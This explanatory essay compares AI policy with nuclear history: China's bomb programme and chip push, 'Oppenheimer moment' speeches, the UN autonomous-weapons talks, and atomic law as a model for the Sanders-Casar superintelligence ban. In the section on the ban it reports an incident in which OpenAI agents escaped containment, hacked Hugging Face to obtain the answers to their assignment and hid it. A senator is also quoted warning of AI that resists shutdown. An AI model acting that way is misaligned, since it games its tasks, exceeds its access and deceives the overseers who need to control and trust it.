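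The work began in the mid-1950s with extensive Soviet help. Moscow supplied a research reactor, missiles to copy and equipment for enriching uranium, and in 1957 it promised a sample atomic bomb. It broke that promise in 1959 and withdrew its experts in the summer of 1960, during the famine that followed Mao's Great Leap Forward. Chinese scientists carried on without them. They tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and launched a satellite in April 1970.

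Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, explains that a poor country managed this by funding only a handful of projects that its leaders thought vital to national security. In 1962 they set up a Central Special Commission, chaired by Premier Zhou Enlai, to oversee all of these projects and draw people and materials from the rest of the economy. Most Chinese industry at the time copied foreign designs, but the weapons scientists had to invent their own because they could not get foreign technology. Cheung adds that this inventiveness seems not to have extended to production, since factories made few strategic weapons in the Mao years.

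In 1999 President Jiang Zemin honoured 23 of the scientists and defined a "two bombs, one satellite spirit" that includes patriotism, self-reliance, hard struggle and large-scale cooperation. Officials remember the programme as a success under embargo and give little weight to the Soviet equipment, or to the training some of the leading scientists had received in the West. Qian Xuesen, who led the missile work, had been a professor at the California Institute of Technology before the United States deported him in 1955. China became self-reliant after several years of learning from others, and its AI companies likewise learned on American chips before Washington restricted the sale of the best ones.

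### What Xi said and what others added

Chinese officials use the related phrases "two bombs, one satellite", the name of the bomb programme, and "new whole-nation system", the official term for directing state and market resources together at chosen technologies.

| Date | Speaker | Subject | Phrase used |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Xi Jinping, at technology companies in Wuhan | Core technologies, especially chips | Two bombs, one satellite |
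| June 2022 | Xi, at a laser company in Wuhan | "Chokepoint" technologies | New whole-nation system |
| March 2023 | Zhu Songchun, political adviser | AGI | Two bombs, one satellite |
| May 2023 | Bai Chunli, former head of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | AI | New whole-nation system |
| June 2024 | Xi, at a national science conference | Science and technology, including AI | New whole-nation system |
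| April 2025 | Xi, at a Politburo session | AI | New whole-nation system |
| November 2026 | *People's Daily* headline | Science and technology | Two bombs, one satellite |

Xi made his 2018 remark on a tour that included a subsidiary of the chipmaker Yangtze Memory Technologies, soon after the United States barred American suppliers from dealing with ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company. According to Axios' *China sounds alarm on tech self-reliance*, he recalled that the Chinese had "tightened our belts, gritted our teeth" to build the bombs and the satellite, and said the country must now "cast aside illusions and rely on ourselves". New America's *Xi Jinping Puts 'Indigenous Innovation' and 'Core Technologies' at the Center* (2018) notes that Beijing had no definitive list of core technologies, though the hardware and algorithms behind advanced AI had recently joined the likely candidates.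 AI was therefore at most one of the technologies Xi had in mind.

When Xi spoke about AI itself, he talked more about opportunity. According to Qianlong's *The Chinese Way of AI Development* (2026), he told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, in October 2018 that AI development was a strategic question that would help decide whether China could seize the opportunities of a new technological revolution. The Politburo held another session on AI on 25 April 2025. According to the official readout (2025), Xi told colleagues to make full use of the new whole-nation system, face up to gaps in basic theory and key technologies, and concentrate on advanced chips and basic software. He wanted companies to lead innovation, supported by tax policy and government purchasing. He also spoke of unprecedented risks and asked for systems to monitor the technology, give early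 warning and respond to emergencies. The readout does not mention the bomb programme or AGI.

The *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, has made the comparison more freely. Its article *Carry Forward the "Two Bombs, One Satellite" Spirit* (2026) urges readers to help make China a science and technology power. It opens with words from Xi praising the spirit of the Long March, the Communist army's retreat across China in the 1930s, so the link to the bomb is the newspaper's own.

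### Zhu Songchun's proposal

Zhu Songchun, a computer scientist at Peking University, directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. He is also a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets every March alongside the national legislature. Its members can submit proposals but cannot pass laws. In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Zhu proposed that China give AGI the status of a contemporary "two bombs, one satellite". In the translation in ChinaTalk's *AI Proposals at 'Two Sessions'*, he said that AGI would matter as much in information technology as the atomic bomb, that it would disrupt military affairs, industry and governance, and that the first country to build it would hold an "ace in the hole". He feared that the American lead would widen, and asked the state to plan research, industry and investment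 funds for AGI under domestic control.

Zhu's proposal is the closest Chinese counterpart to the American commission's call for a Manhattan Project, and it came twenty months earlier. He was asking for money and priority for his own field, so his proposal is weak evidence of what the government intended. Other delegates made more ordinary requests that year. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, wanted a large company and a research institute to form a Chinese version of the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI. Liu Qingfeng of the speech-recognition company iFlytek wanted a public computing platform built on domestic hardware. A year later Liu called for a national approach to AGI, and the South China Morning Post (2024) quoted him as saying that China should "acknowledge the gap" and pool state resources to catch up with American companies. Huanqiu (2023), a state-run news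 site, reported a speech in which Bai Chunli recommended the whole-nation system for AI and also listed weak core technology and a severe shortage of top talent among China's problems.

Beijing has since given AI much more attention without publicly adopting Zhu's proposal. The 15th Five-Year Plan, which guides policy to 2030, came out in March 2026. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, against six in the previous one. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, notes that the planners want "decisive breakthroughs in key core technologies" and a broad programme to put AI into industry, science and public services. They also want to "explore" the development of AGI, a much weaker verb than the ones they use for chips. A secret programme would not appear in a published plan, and the Central Special Commission did not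 publicise its work in the 1960s either. But neither Zhu's proposal nor the plan is enough to show that China is sprinting to AGI.

### How the whole-nation system works now

Under the older "whole-nation system", the party-state gathered whatever a single goal required. The Central Committee added the word "new" in October 2019, when it called for such a system under a "socialist market economy". Xi's reform commission resolved in September 2022 that the market should play the decisive role in allocating resources while the government sets the targets. Xi (2024) used much the same formula in *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference* and complained that other countries still controlled some of the key technologies China needed.

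The Central Science and Technology Commission, which the party created in 2023, is at the top. Ding Xuexiang, formerly Xi's chief of staff, directs it. It chooses national research tasks and major projects, and the science ministry serves as its secretariat. Cheung regards its creation as nearly a complete return to the party-led arrangements of the Cold War, although it oversees a far larger and more commercial system than Zhou Enlai's commission did. By mid-2024, more than ten provinces had set up their own commissions, many headed jointly by the provincial party secretary and the governor.

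Much of the work then goes to innovation consortia. For the most strategic tasks, a central agency arranges a consortium and puts a state-owned company in charge, with universities, research institutes and private companies as core members. These consortia are the "national teams", and the state hopes to turn the strongest companies into national champions. About two dozen consortia operate at the central level, in fields such as industrial software, carbon fibre and computing networks. In the provinces, local companies and officials have formed thousands of looser ones for commercial reasons.

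Some Chinese analysts say openly that the bomb programme is a poor template for AI. Cheung cites a 2020 article in the state magazine *Liaowang* in which Hu Yongshun argued that nuclear weapons, like aircraft engines, belonged to a single industry, so the state could hand a project to one research organisation. AI and quantum technology draw on many fields, he argued, so teams have to come from several industries and compete for their place. His example of the new method was the Chang'e 4 moon mission, which accepted research bids from outside the space industry. Hu probably exaggerates how self-contained the bomb programme was, since the official "spirit" celebrates large-scale cooperation, but his argument about AI does not depend on that.

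### The lithography project

The effort that most resembles the 1960s is in chipmaking equipment. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints circuits on silicon with light of very short wavelength. A laser hits droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second, turning them into a plasma that gives off the light, and very precise mirrors focus it. Only ASML, a Dutch company, has brought these machines to market. They cost around $250 million each, and ASML has never sold one to a customer in China.

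Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that a team in Shenzhen had finished a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine early that year. Former ASML engineers had worked out the design by studying the company's machines. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor and produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

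The name "Manhattan Project" came from anonymous people who knew about the work, and Chinese authorities did not comment. Parts of the comparison fit well. Recruits received identity cards with false names, which they had to use at work. Huawei, the electronics company that coordinates the firms and institutes involved, isolates its teams so they do not know what the others are doing. Many employees sleep on site during the week. The project falls under the chip strategy that state media say Ding Xuexiang runs.

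Yet the team is copying a machine that has been on sale for years, which makes the work more like China's bomb than America's. The team also relies on foreign parts, as the bomb programme relied on Soviet ones. Engineers salvage components from old ASML machines and use restricted parts from Nikon and Canon, sometimes bought through intermediaries that hide the buyer. They have had particular trouble matching the optics that the German company Zeiss supplies to ASML. One of the people told Reuters that the aim was to have the United States "100% kicked out" of China's supply chains, a goal the prototype was still far from meeting.

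### Where the likeness fails

A state can organise a drive to reproduce a known machine more confidently than a drive to reach AGI. Four other countries had already tested atomic bombs when China tested its own in 1964, so its scientists knew that a bomb could be built and roughly what it had to do. Chinese engineers working on EUV lithography know the same about their machine, and Jeff Koch, a chip analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that they "aren't starting from zero". Nobody had that assurance about AGI when Zhu made his proposal.

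The bomb was also useful despite coming nineteen years after the first American test, because it gave other powers a strong reason not to attack China. A chip nineteen years behind the leaders would be useless for training a frontier model. ASML and its customers keep improving their products, so Chinese engineers who match today's machines in 2030 may still be behind.

The 1960s scientists needed only a few working devices, for one customer that would pay almost any price. A chip factory has to achieve a high yield, meaning that most of the chips on each silicon wafer work, month after month and at a cost that buyers accept. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but the first commercial chips made with EUV came in 2019. The Chinese government has allowed about three years to get from prototype to chips, although its engineers can study the finished product. Cheung finds that the Mao-era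 system was good at research but poor at output, so the precedent is least encouraging for production, where China now most needs help.

China had tried heavy state spending on chips before. *Xi Jinping's Vision for Tech Self-Reliance in China Runs Into Reality* (Yuan, 2022) reported that Xi seemed unhappy with the results of the investment that followed his Wuhan visit. In a 2023 assessment cited by Cheung, Chinese experts expected the country's integrated circuits to trail the world's leaders in 2030, even as its robots and machine tools caught up. There has been some progress, though. In 2018 a newspaper close to the science ministry listed 35 chokepoint technologies that foreigners controlled, and five years later a review by Chinese media put the number at 14.

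Mobilisation can also waste scarce resources. Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the consultancy Trivium China, explains in the DigiChina collection that local governments raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often with little regard for demand or electricity supply. This scattered a limited stock of AI chips across the country. The new plan tries to fix this by pooling computing power nationally and steering organisations towards large cloud providers. Schaefer thinks the state can still make a difference here, whereas advanced chipmaking has become an engineering problem that it can do little more to speed up.

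Zhou Enlai's commission had no private laboratories to work with, but private companies now build the leading Chinese models. The best known is DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund. AFP's *Xi says China must 'overcome' AI chip challenges* (2025) described its R1 model, released in January 2025, as matching American competitors at a lower cost. Planners seem to have learned from this success. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes in the same collection that the 15th Five-Year Plan promises leading companies "greater autonomy" in choosing technical routes and partners on state-funded projects.

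DeepSeek has also released models that support Huawei's Ascend chips. This is some evidence of progress towards self-reliance, because a private developer that has to please its users is a more demanding judge of a chip than a government committed to buying it. The private developer's role also fits the "new" part of the whole-nation system better than it fits the legend of the 1960s. However, DeepSeek's support does not show that the chips can train a new frontier model, and China still has far less computing power than the United States.

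### Catching up and arriving first

The Manhattan Project produced the first atomic bomb, and Americans who want another such project usually mean that the United States must reach AGI before anyone else. China's programme made it the fifth country with a bomb, and officials who invoke it mostly mean that China must be able to make what others might withhold. China could achieve that even if American models remained better, whereas the American commission's goal requires the United States to be first.

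This difference is real but easy to overstate. Zhu used the Chinese precedent to argue for being first, and Xi told the Politburo in 2025 that China must seize the lead in AI as well as close its gaps. Chorzempa finds the two governments' rhetoric strikingly similar. American planners want unchallenged technological dominance, while Chinese planners want to "win the strategic initiative" and use the language of storming fortified positions. In his 2025 New Year's Eve address, Xi sounded more as if China were leading than catching up, presenting it as one of the world's fastest-rising economies in innovation, according to Bloomberg's *Xi touts China's AI, chip wins in triumphant New Year's speech* (2025).

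The appeal of self-reliance also depends on how other countries behave. In Xi's 2018 account, American restrictions replace the Soviet withdrawal, so each new restriction makes the comparison more persuasive at home. The scholar Ross Terrill once judged that most of the reasons for self-reliance had "dried up" as China opened to the world, according to China Leadership Monitor, a journal on Chinese politics. Beijing returned to the idea as Washington cut off advanced chips and increased scrutiny of Chinese investors and students. Chip restrictions meant to keep the United States ahead may well slow China down, as Reuters' sources say they have for years. But they also give Chinese officials their best argument for a domestic industry that no foreign government could cut off.

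A Chinese government that only wanted protection from embargoes would build its own chips, software and data centres, and so would one preparing a sprint to AGI. An American official deciding whether to race therefore can't easily infer China's aim from these early investments. The published texts support the embargo explanation better. Once the chips exist, however, China's leaders could change their aim much faster than they built the industry, and the United States would have lost its main means of stopping them.

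## The "Oppenheimer moment" in speeches about AI

Speakers who call the present an "Oppenheimer moment" are asking what the makers of a dangerous technology, or their governments, have a responsibility to do about it, whereas officials who cite the Manhattan Project or "two bombs, one satellite" usually want their country to build something. The phrase refers to J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed Los Alamos. It can support opposing answers, and within a year of its becoming popular a defence contractor had used it to argue for AI weapons and a foreign minister had used it to argue for restricting them.

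The film director Christopher Nolan popularised the phrase in July 2023, just before the release of his film *Oppenheimer*. At a New York screening on 15 July, he said that leading AI researchers called the present their Oppenheimer moment (CGTN, 2023). According to Syfy Wire, he explained that they were looking to the physicist's story to ask what scientists owe the world when their inventions may have unintended consequences. Nolan himself emphasised accountability, which he connected to that summer's Hollywood strikes, which were partly about AI, in Rolling Stone UK's *Christopher Nolan warns that AI is reaching an ‘Oppenheimer moment’*. He also feared that AI systems would end up in charge of nuclear weapons.

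American senators were already comparing AI with the bomb. At a hearing in May 2023, Josh Hawley asked whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. When the same subcommittee met again ten days after Nolan's panel, its chair, Richard Blumenthal, warned of an AI that resists being turned off and of one that starts a nuclear response to an attack that never happened (transcript in Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I*, 2024). He wanted companies doing high-risk AI development to be licensed. None of the senators' opening statements mentioned Oppenheimer.

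### What Oppenheimer did

| Date | Oppenheimer's part | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| 1942–45 | Led the laboratory that designed the bombs | Tested one in July 1945 |
| June 1945 | Advised, with three other physicists, that there was no acceptable alternative to using the bomb | Destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August |
| 1946 | Helped draft a plan for international control | Presented a revised version to the United Nations, without success |
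| October 1949 | Chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb | Ordered work on the bomb in January 1950 |
| 1954 | Defended himself at a security hearing | Took away his clearance |

In every case, Oppenheimer advised or carried out a policy and the government made the decision. His 1945 advice matched what officials already intended. The four physicists added that they had no special competence in the political and military problems the bomb had created.

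After the war, Oppenheimer advocated arms control and opposed plans for massive nuclear bombing, which he considered genocidal, according to WNYC's *'Like it or not, we live in Oppenheimer's world'*. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was among the charges against him in 1954. The energy secretary reversed the decision on his clearance in 2022, 55 years after his death.

### Karp's case for building AI weapons

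Alex Karp heads Palantir, whose software helps American and allied forces select targets and plan missions. His essay *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (Karp, 2023) appeared in the *New York Times* on the day of the July Senate hearing. Fortune (2023) called him the latest of many to draw the parallel.

Karp writes that even the scientists who build large language models do not understand how they work, and that fears about them are "not unjustified". He wants guardrails to stop AI programs from connecting themselves to power grids, defence networks and air traffic control. But he rejects a halt to development, because America's adversaries would not join it. He cites the economist Thomas Schelling's idea that the power to hurt is bargaining power, and argues that a democracy that declines to build AI weapons will negotiate from weakness. He also argues that a lasting peace often depends on a credible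 threat of war. He criticises the Google and Microsoft employees who protested against military contracts in 2018 and 2019, and says that Silicon Valley's engineers owe a debt to the country that made their fortunes possible.

Karp ends with an episode from before Los Alamos that he wants readers to imitate, the 1939 letter in which Albert Einstein, helped by Leó Szilárd, urged President Roosevelt to act quickly on atomic research. Karp writes that the bomb's raw power and strategic potential prompted the letter, but he leaves out the main motive, which was fear of a German bomb. Einstein later said that he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build one. A real rival is easier to identify for AI weapons than for AGI, since both sides in the war in Ukraine already use increasingly autonomous drones.

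Karp also quotes Oppenheimer's remark that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and his statement that physicists had "known sin". But he does not mention Oppenheimer's advice in 1949, when advocates of the hydrogen bomb made an argument much like Karp's, that the Soviet Union would build one anyway. Oppenheimer and most of his committee replied that an American programme would not deter the Soviets, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough for retaliation. Karp could answer that Soviet scientists had already begun work on a hydrogen bomb, so American restraint might have gained nothing.

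He acknowledges that Palantir "has a stake in this debate" but says its interests align with the country's. Readers can reasonably discount that assurance, since the policy he recommends would bring his company more customers. The Nation (2025) criticised his later book as supporting a new global arms race in technology.

### Schallenberg's case for binding rules

On 29 April 2024 Alexander Schallenberg, then Austria's foreign minister, opened a conference in Vienna on autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force without further human intervention once activated. Delegates from 144 states attended. Schallenberg called the present "the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation" and told the delegates not to let it pass without action, according to *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law*, an account by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. He wanted governments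 to guarantee that people, not machines, decide who lives and who dies. He also said the "preventative window" was closing, as Klare reported in *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (2024).

The phrase then appeared in diplomatic documents. According to Digital Journal's *Vienna conference urges regulation of AI weapons*, the conference chair used it in a summary to warn that geopolitical tensions could lead a scientific breakthrough "down a very dangerous path". Austria sent the summary to the UN secretary-general. In a separate submission that year, Austria wrote more cautiously that this "could be" the Oppenheimer moment of our generation.

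In the submission, Austria called for a binding treaty by 2026. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately explain, predict or control, and those that target people in ways that violate human dignity. Other autonomous weapons would have to stay under "meaningful human control", and an operator would need to understand how the weapon works and assess where it will be used. Some would also need limits on their operating time, area, types of target and number of attacks. Austria argued that accountability cannot pass to a machine, and that without such rules an arms race could make wars easier to start and put the weapons in the hands of armed groups.

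The journal Ethik und Militär reads Schallenberg's phrase as an appeal to the responsibility of political leaders, whereas the researchers Nolan described were asking about their own responsibility. Oppenheimer's life is an awkward model for prevention because he supported the bomb's use in 1945 and worked for international control only afterwards. Niels Bohr's wartime appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt fits Schallenberg's argument better, although neither leader took his advice.

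Even Alexander Kmentt, the conference's architect and Austria's top disarmament official, doubted that nuclear remedies would work for autonomous weapons. He said that "a classical approach to arms control doesn't work" because these weapons combine several dual-use technologies instead of forming a single weapons system. According to *AI takes center stage in target selection and strikes* (Tirone, 2024), he thought export controls and existing humanitarian law could help keep the weapons in check.

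### From weapons to superintelligence

In 2025, Austria took the phrase to the Internet Governance Forum, a UN-convened meeting on internet policy. *Open Forum #79 A Oppenheimer Moment* (2025), an hour-long roundtable there, was still about autonomous weapons.

In 2026, people drawing similar parallels more often had general AI in mind. The British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, referred to Hiroshima instead of Oppenheimer. In a July essay for the think tank Chatham House, she wrote that the world could not wait for "an AI equivalent of Hiroshima" before agreeing rules (Stan, 2026, *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules*). She said that international agreement on nuclear weapons came only after people had seen what the bomb could do. She is right, but it took many years. The 1946 plan failed, and Washington and Moscow did not even ban open-air nuclear tests until 1963. A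 catastrophe may not be enough to produce an agreement, which strengthens her case for starting early.

A cheap drone that recognises tanks and attacks them by itself is an autonomous weapon, but it does not require AGI. The rules Austria wants would govern when armed forces may use it. A frontier model could do great harm without being a weapon, for example by helping someone make a pathogen. A ban on machines that choose human targets would not restrict the training of such a model, and today's drones would stay in service if frontier training were paused. Karp starts one essay with GPT-4, a language model in which some researchers saw "sparks" of AGI, and ends it by defending military software. His argument that adversaries are arming may justify the software, but it has little bearing on whether anyone should build AGI.

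### Scientists' responsibility

Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, asks why people at AI companies keep working on a superintelligence they think might destroy civilisation. He looks for answers in Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls told the British government that the bomb might be unsuitable for Britain to use because it would kill so many civilians. They also argued that Germany might be developing one and that the best reply was to threaten to use the same weapon. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, decided in 1941 that the bomb was inevitable, and he started taking sleeping pills, which he was still taking 28 years later.

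Tallarita writes that AI developers give the same reasons, and concludes that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will very probably build it. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) draws the opposite lesson from the Manhattan Project, that scientists have considerable influence and therefore a profound responsibility.

The record of the 1940s gives some support to each view, since individual scientists could refuse, but too few did to change the outcome. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos after learning in late 1944 that Germany was not close to a bomb. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, although the reason many of them had joined was gone. In July 1945 Szilárd collected some 70 signatures on a petition against using the bomb on Japan before giving it a chance to surrender on published terms. Oppenheimer discouraged people from circulating it at Los Alamos.

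AI researchers have more room to act, because they can speak publicly and move to a competitor. Karp's complaint is evidence of their influence, since he recalls that Google declined to renew a Pentagon contract after its employees protested. But the Pentagon could go to other companies, and Palantir later took on work for the same programme. If one company's staff refuse the work, the main effect may therefore be that another company does it.

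Some executives accept part of the responsibility. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke to an International Monetary Fund audience in October 2026 about the speed of AI progress. In his introduction to the text of the speech in *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) described himself as both a narrator and an agent of what is happening in AI, and said he was trying to be clear about his "own culpability".

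### Who decides

Clark's position differs from Oppenheimer's because his company can decide when to release what it makes, while Oppenheimer could not have sold the bomb or kept it from the army. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". He also announced measures to protect Britain from increasingly powerful models, as Carrillo (2026) reported in *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event*. His advice to developers assumes that companies will judge the risks of their own products. At the July 2023 Senate Judiciary Committee hearing, Hawley described AI under the control of one, two or three corporations as "the true nightmare".

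a16z's *AI's Oppenheimer Moment*, published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, makes the difference vivid with a thought experiment. Oppenheimer runs a private company with two atomic bombs in stock. The American government wants to buy them to end the war with Japan, and he replies that he and his board are not comfortable with their use against cities. Readers who believe the bombings were wrong may admire this Oppenheimer. Even they might hesitate to give a company's board a veto over a war, and the same board could just as well approve something that the government thought reckless.

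Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies to a president with sole authority over a nuclear launch, but she also explains how the two differ. A nuclear launch could kill multitudes in half an hour, whereas a released model does its harm later, when users apply it to malicious purposes such as cyberattacks. She quotes two other experts who argue that nothing in the nuclear world compares to giving the public a capability that anyone can use and improve.

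The delay changes what a company can still do and what it can be held responsible for. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and withdraw the model, whereas a president cannot recall a missile. The company loses that option if it publishes the weights. The harm also depends on what a user decides to do, so an executive can blame the user in a way that a president who orders a strike cannot blame the missile crew. Members of Congress have proposed limiting the president's power to order a nuclear first strike, arguing that more than one person should decide. A similar rule for AI would require someone outside the company to approve a release and to judge how millions of strangers might use the model.

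### The UN talks after Vienna

Austria's campaign began before Schallenberg adopted the phrase. In 2023 it introduced the first UN resolution on autonomous weapons, which 164 states supported. That October the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross called for a treaty by 2026.

The main talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a treaty. Klare found that most participants in Vienna seemed ready to move the talks to the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. But *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that 96 states attended General Assembly consultations in New York in May 2025, and most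 still preferred Geneva for the time being.

The Geneva talks made some progress. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate an instrument, without specifying whether it should be binding. Most states also endorsed the term "context-appropriate human control and judgment" to describe what a lawful weapon needs, although the United States denied that existing law requires it. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini Symposium*, Kmentt (2026) hoped in August 2026 that the experts' draft would become the basis for negotiations at the convention's review conference that November.

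The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia maintained that existing humanitarian law covers the weapons. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the compromise a "significant step forward", but the Red Cross regretted it.

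Austria thus missed the deadline it had endorsed in 2024, and the two powers that opposed binding limits before Vienna still opposed them afterwards. Austria's appeal may have helped to keep other governments engaged, but they had backed the 2023 resolution before they heard it. The clearest gain is that the experts, previously asked to formulate "elements" of an instrument, are to draft the instrument itself in 2027 and 2028. Only then will governments decide whether it should be binding.

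## Atomic energy law as a model for controlling AI companies

American lawmakers who want to control AI companies have a precedent in atomic energy law. Since 1946, federal law has determined who may own nuclear material, what people may publish about it and how long they can go to prison for building a bomb without permission. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and compared its prison terms to those for unlawful work on nuclear weapons. Although President Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI, his administration decided that summer when one company could offer its best models, much as the old atomic regulator decided which reactors could run.

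### The Atomic Energy Acts

Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 after a long argument over whether soldiers or civilians should control the bomb, and it chose civilians. At the start of 1947, a five-member Atomic Energy Commission took over the Manhattan Project's factories, laboratories and bombs. It owned all the fissile material in the country and almost every plant that could make it. A company could run such a plant as a contractor, as DuPont had done at Hanford, but could not own one. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for atomic weapons.

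The Act also created a class of secrets called "restricted data", which covers how to make atomic weapons, produce fissile material or get power from it. Unlike other government information, which becomes secret when an official classifies it, restricted data is secret from the moment anyone works it out until the government releases it, so lawyers call it "born secret". On a literal reading, a physicist with no government job could break the law by publishing her own calculations.

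The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 could not stop other countries from building nuclear weapons. Its secrecy rules cut Britain off from American nuclear research, even though British scientists had worked at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, and Britain did so in 1952.

By 1954, American companies wanted to build nuclear power stations. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let them own and operate reactors under licence, while the Atomic Energy Commission kept ownership of the fuel until Congress allowed private ownership in 1964. Applicants had to show that their reactors would be safe, and people whose interests were affected could ask for a hearing. The government kept its monopoly on nuclear weapons. The commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power, and critics complained that it put promotion first. Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave its regulatory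 work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Most of its other operations, including the weapons laboratories, ended up in the Department of Energy.

The penalties have changed, and today anyone who knowingly helps to develop an atomic weapon without authority, or possesses one, faces at least 25 years in prison.

### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders and Casar's 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, a definition that would have banned AGI as well. The bill they introduced on 23 September sets a higher threshold. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it covers any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, as well as any that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment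 of humanity.

The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI, which its sponsors define as systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. By outside estimates, OpenAI passed that mark with GPT-4 in 2023. The pause would start immediately and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had written clear rules. After that, a company would need a federal charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported.

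The bill's most far-reaching part concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical reading of the bill's text, counts six. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Others include the ability to hack into computers, deceive humans, modify the system's own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that showed even one of these traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it.

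People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The government would dissolve companies that broke it, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

### What the bill takes from atomic law

The sponsors describe the 20-year term as similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and news reports repeated the comparison. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* said Sanders wanted superintelligence to be "as radioactive as enriched uranium". The comparison between the penalties is loose, because twenty years is the maximum under a separate statute for helping a foreign terrorist power's weapons programme and is less than the minimum for building an atomic bomb.

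The bill is also harsher in that its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. People don't build atomic bombs by accident, so a law against knowingly building one covers nearly everyone it should. AI developers, however, often discover what a model can do only after training it, so a careless company could escape punishment under a law that covered only deliberate violations. If the law also covers recklessness, a jury must decide how much the company should have foreseen.

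The precursor rule is the one that can most plausibly be traced to atomic energy law. In 1946, Congress took control of nuclear material and the plants that produced it, because anyone who had enough plutonium had already done much of the work of building a bomb. Sanders and Casar likewise want to stop AI developers at an earlier step, when the law can still make a difference.

The sponsors depart completely from atomic law on ownership. The Atomic Energy Acts gave the American government a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and it went on to build tens of thousands of them. According to the sponsors' summary, no person or entity could develop superintelligence, and the new department would supervise the destruction of any that appeared. American law on biological weapons is a closer model. President Nixon renounced those weapons in 1969, and in 1990 Congress made it a crime to develop or possess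 them. The summary also contains no equivalent of atomic law's born-secret information.

### The arguments over a ban

The sponsors argue that companies are already losing control of their systems. Their main example is from July 2026, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped containment during a safety exercise. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment and tried to hide what they were doing. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. The announcement also accuses OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic of racing ahead even though each had promised to pause or stop development if its models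 became too dangerous. Casar said that cutting-edge AI is "less regulated than the average food truck".

Some people who build these systems agree. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence might turn out wonderfully or disastrously, and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path.

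The sharpest criticism concerns the traits. Reason points out that the sponsors themselves say today's models can hack into computers and automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the bill would outlaw products that people already use. The department could order a company to remove a dangerous capability, but a model that is good at programming will probably be good at speeding up AI research too, and it would be hard to remove one skill without the other. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. Critics can cite this as proof that the ban would hit existing systems, while supporters can answer that this is the process they want to stop.

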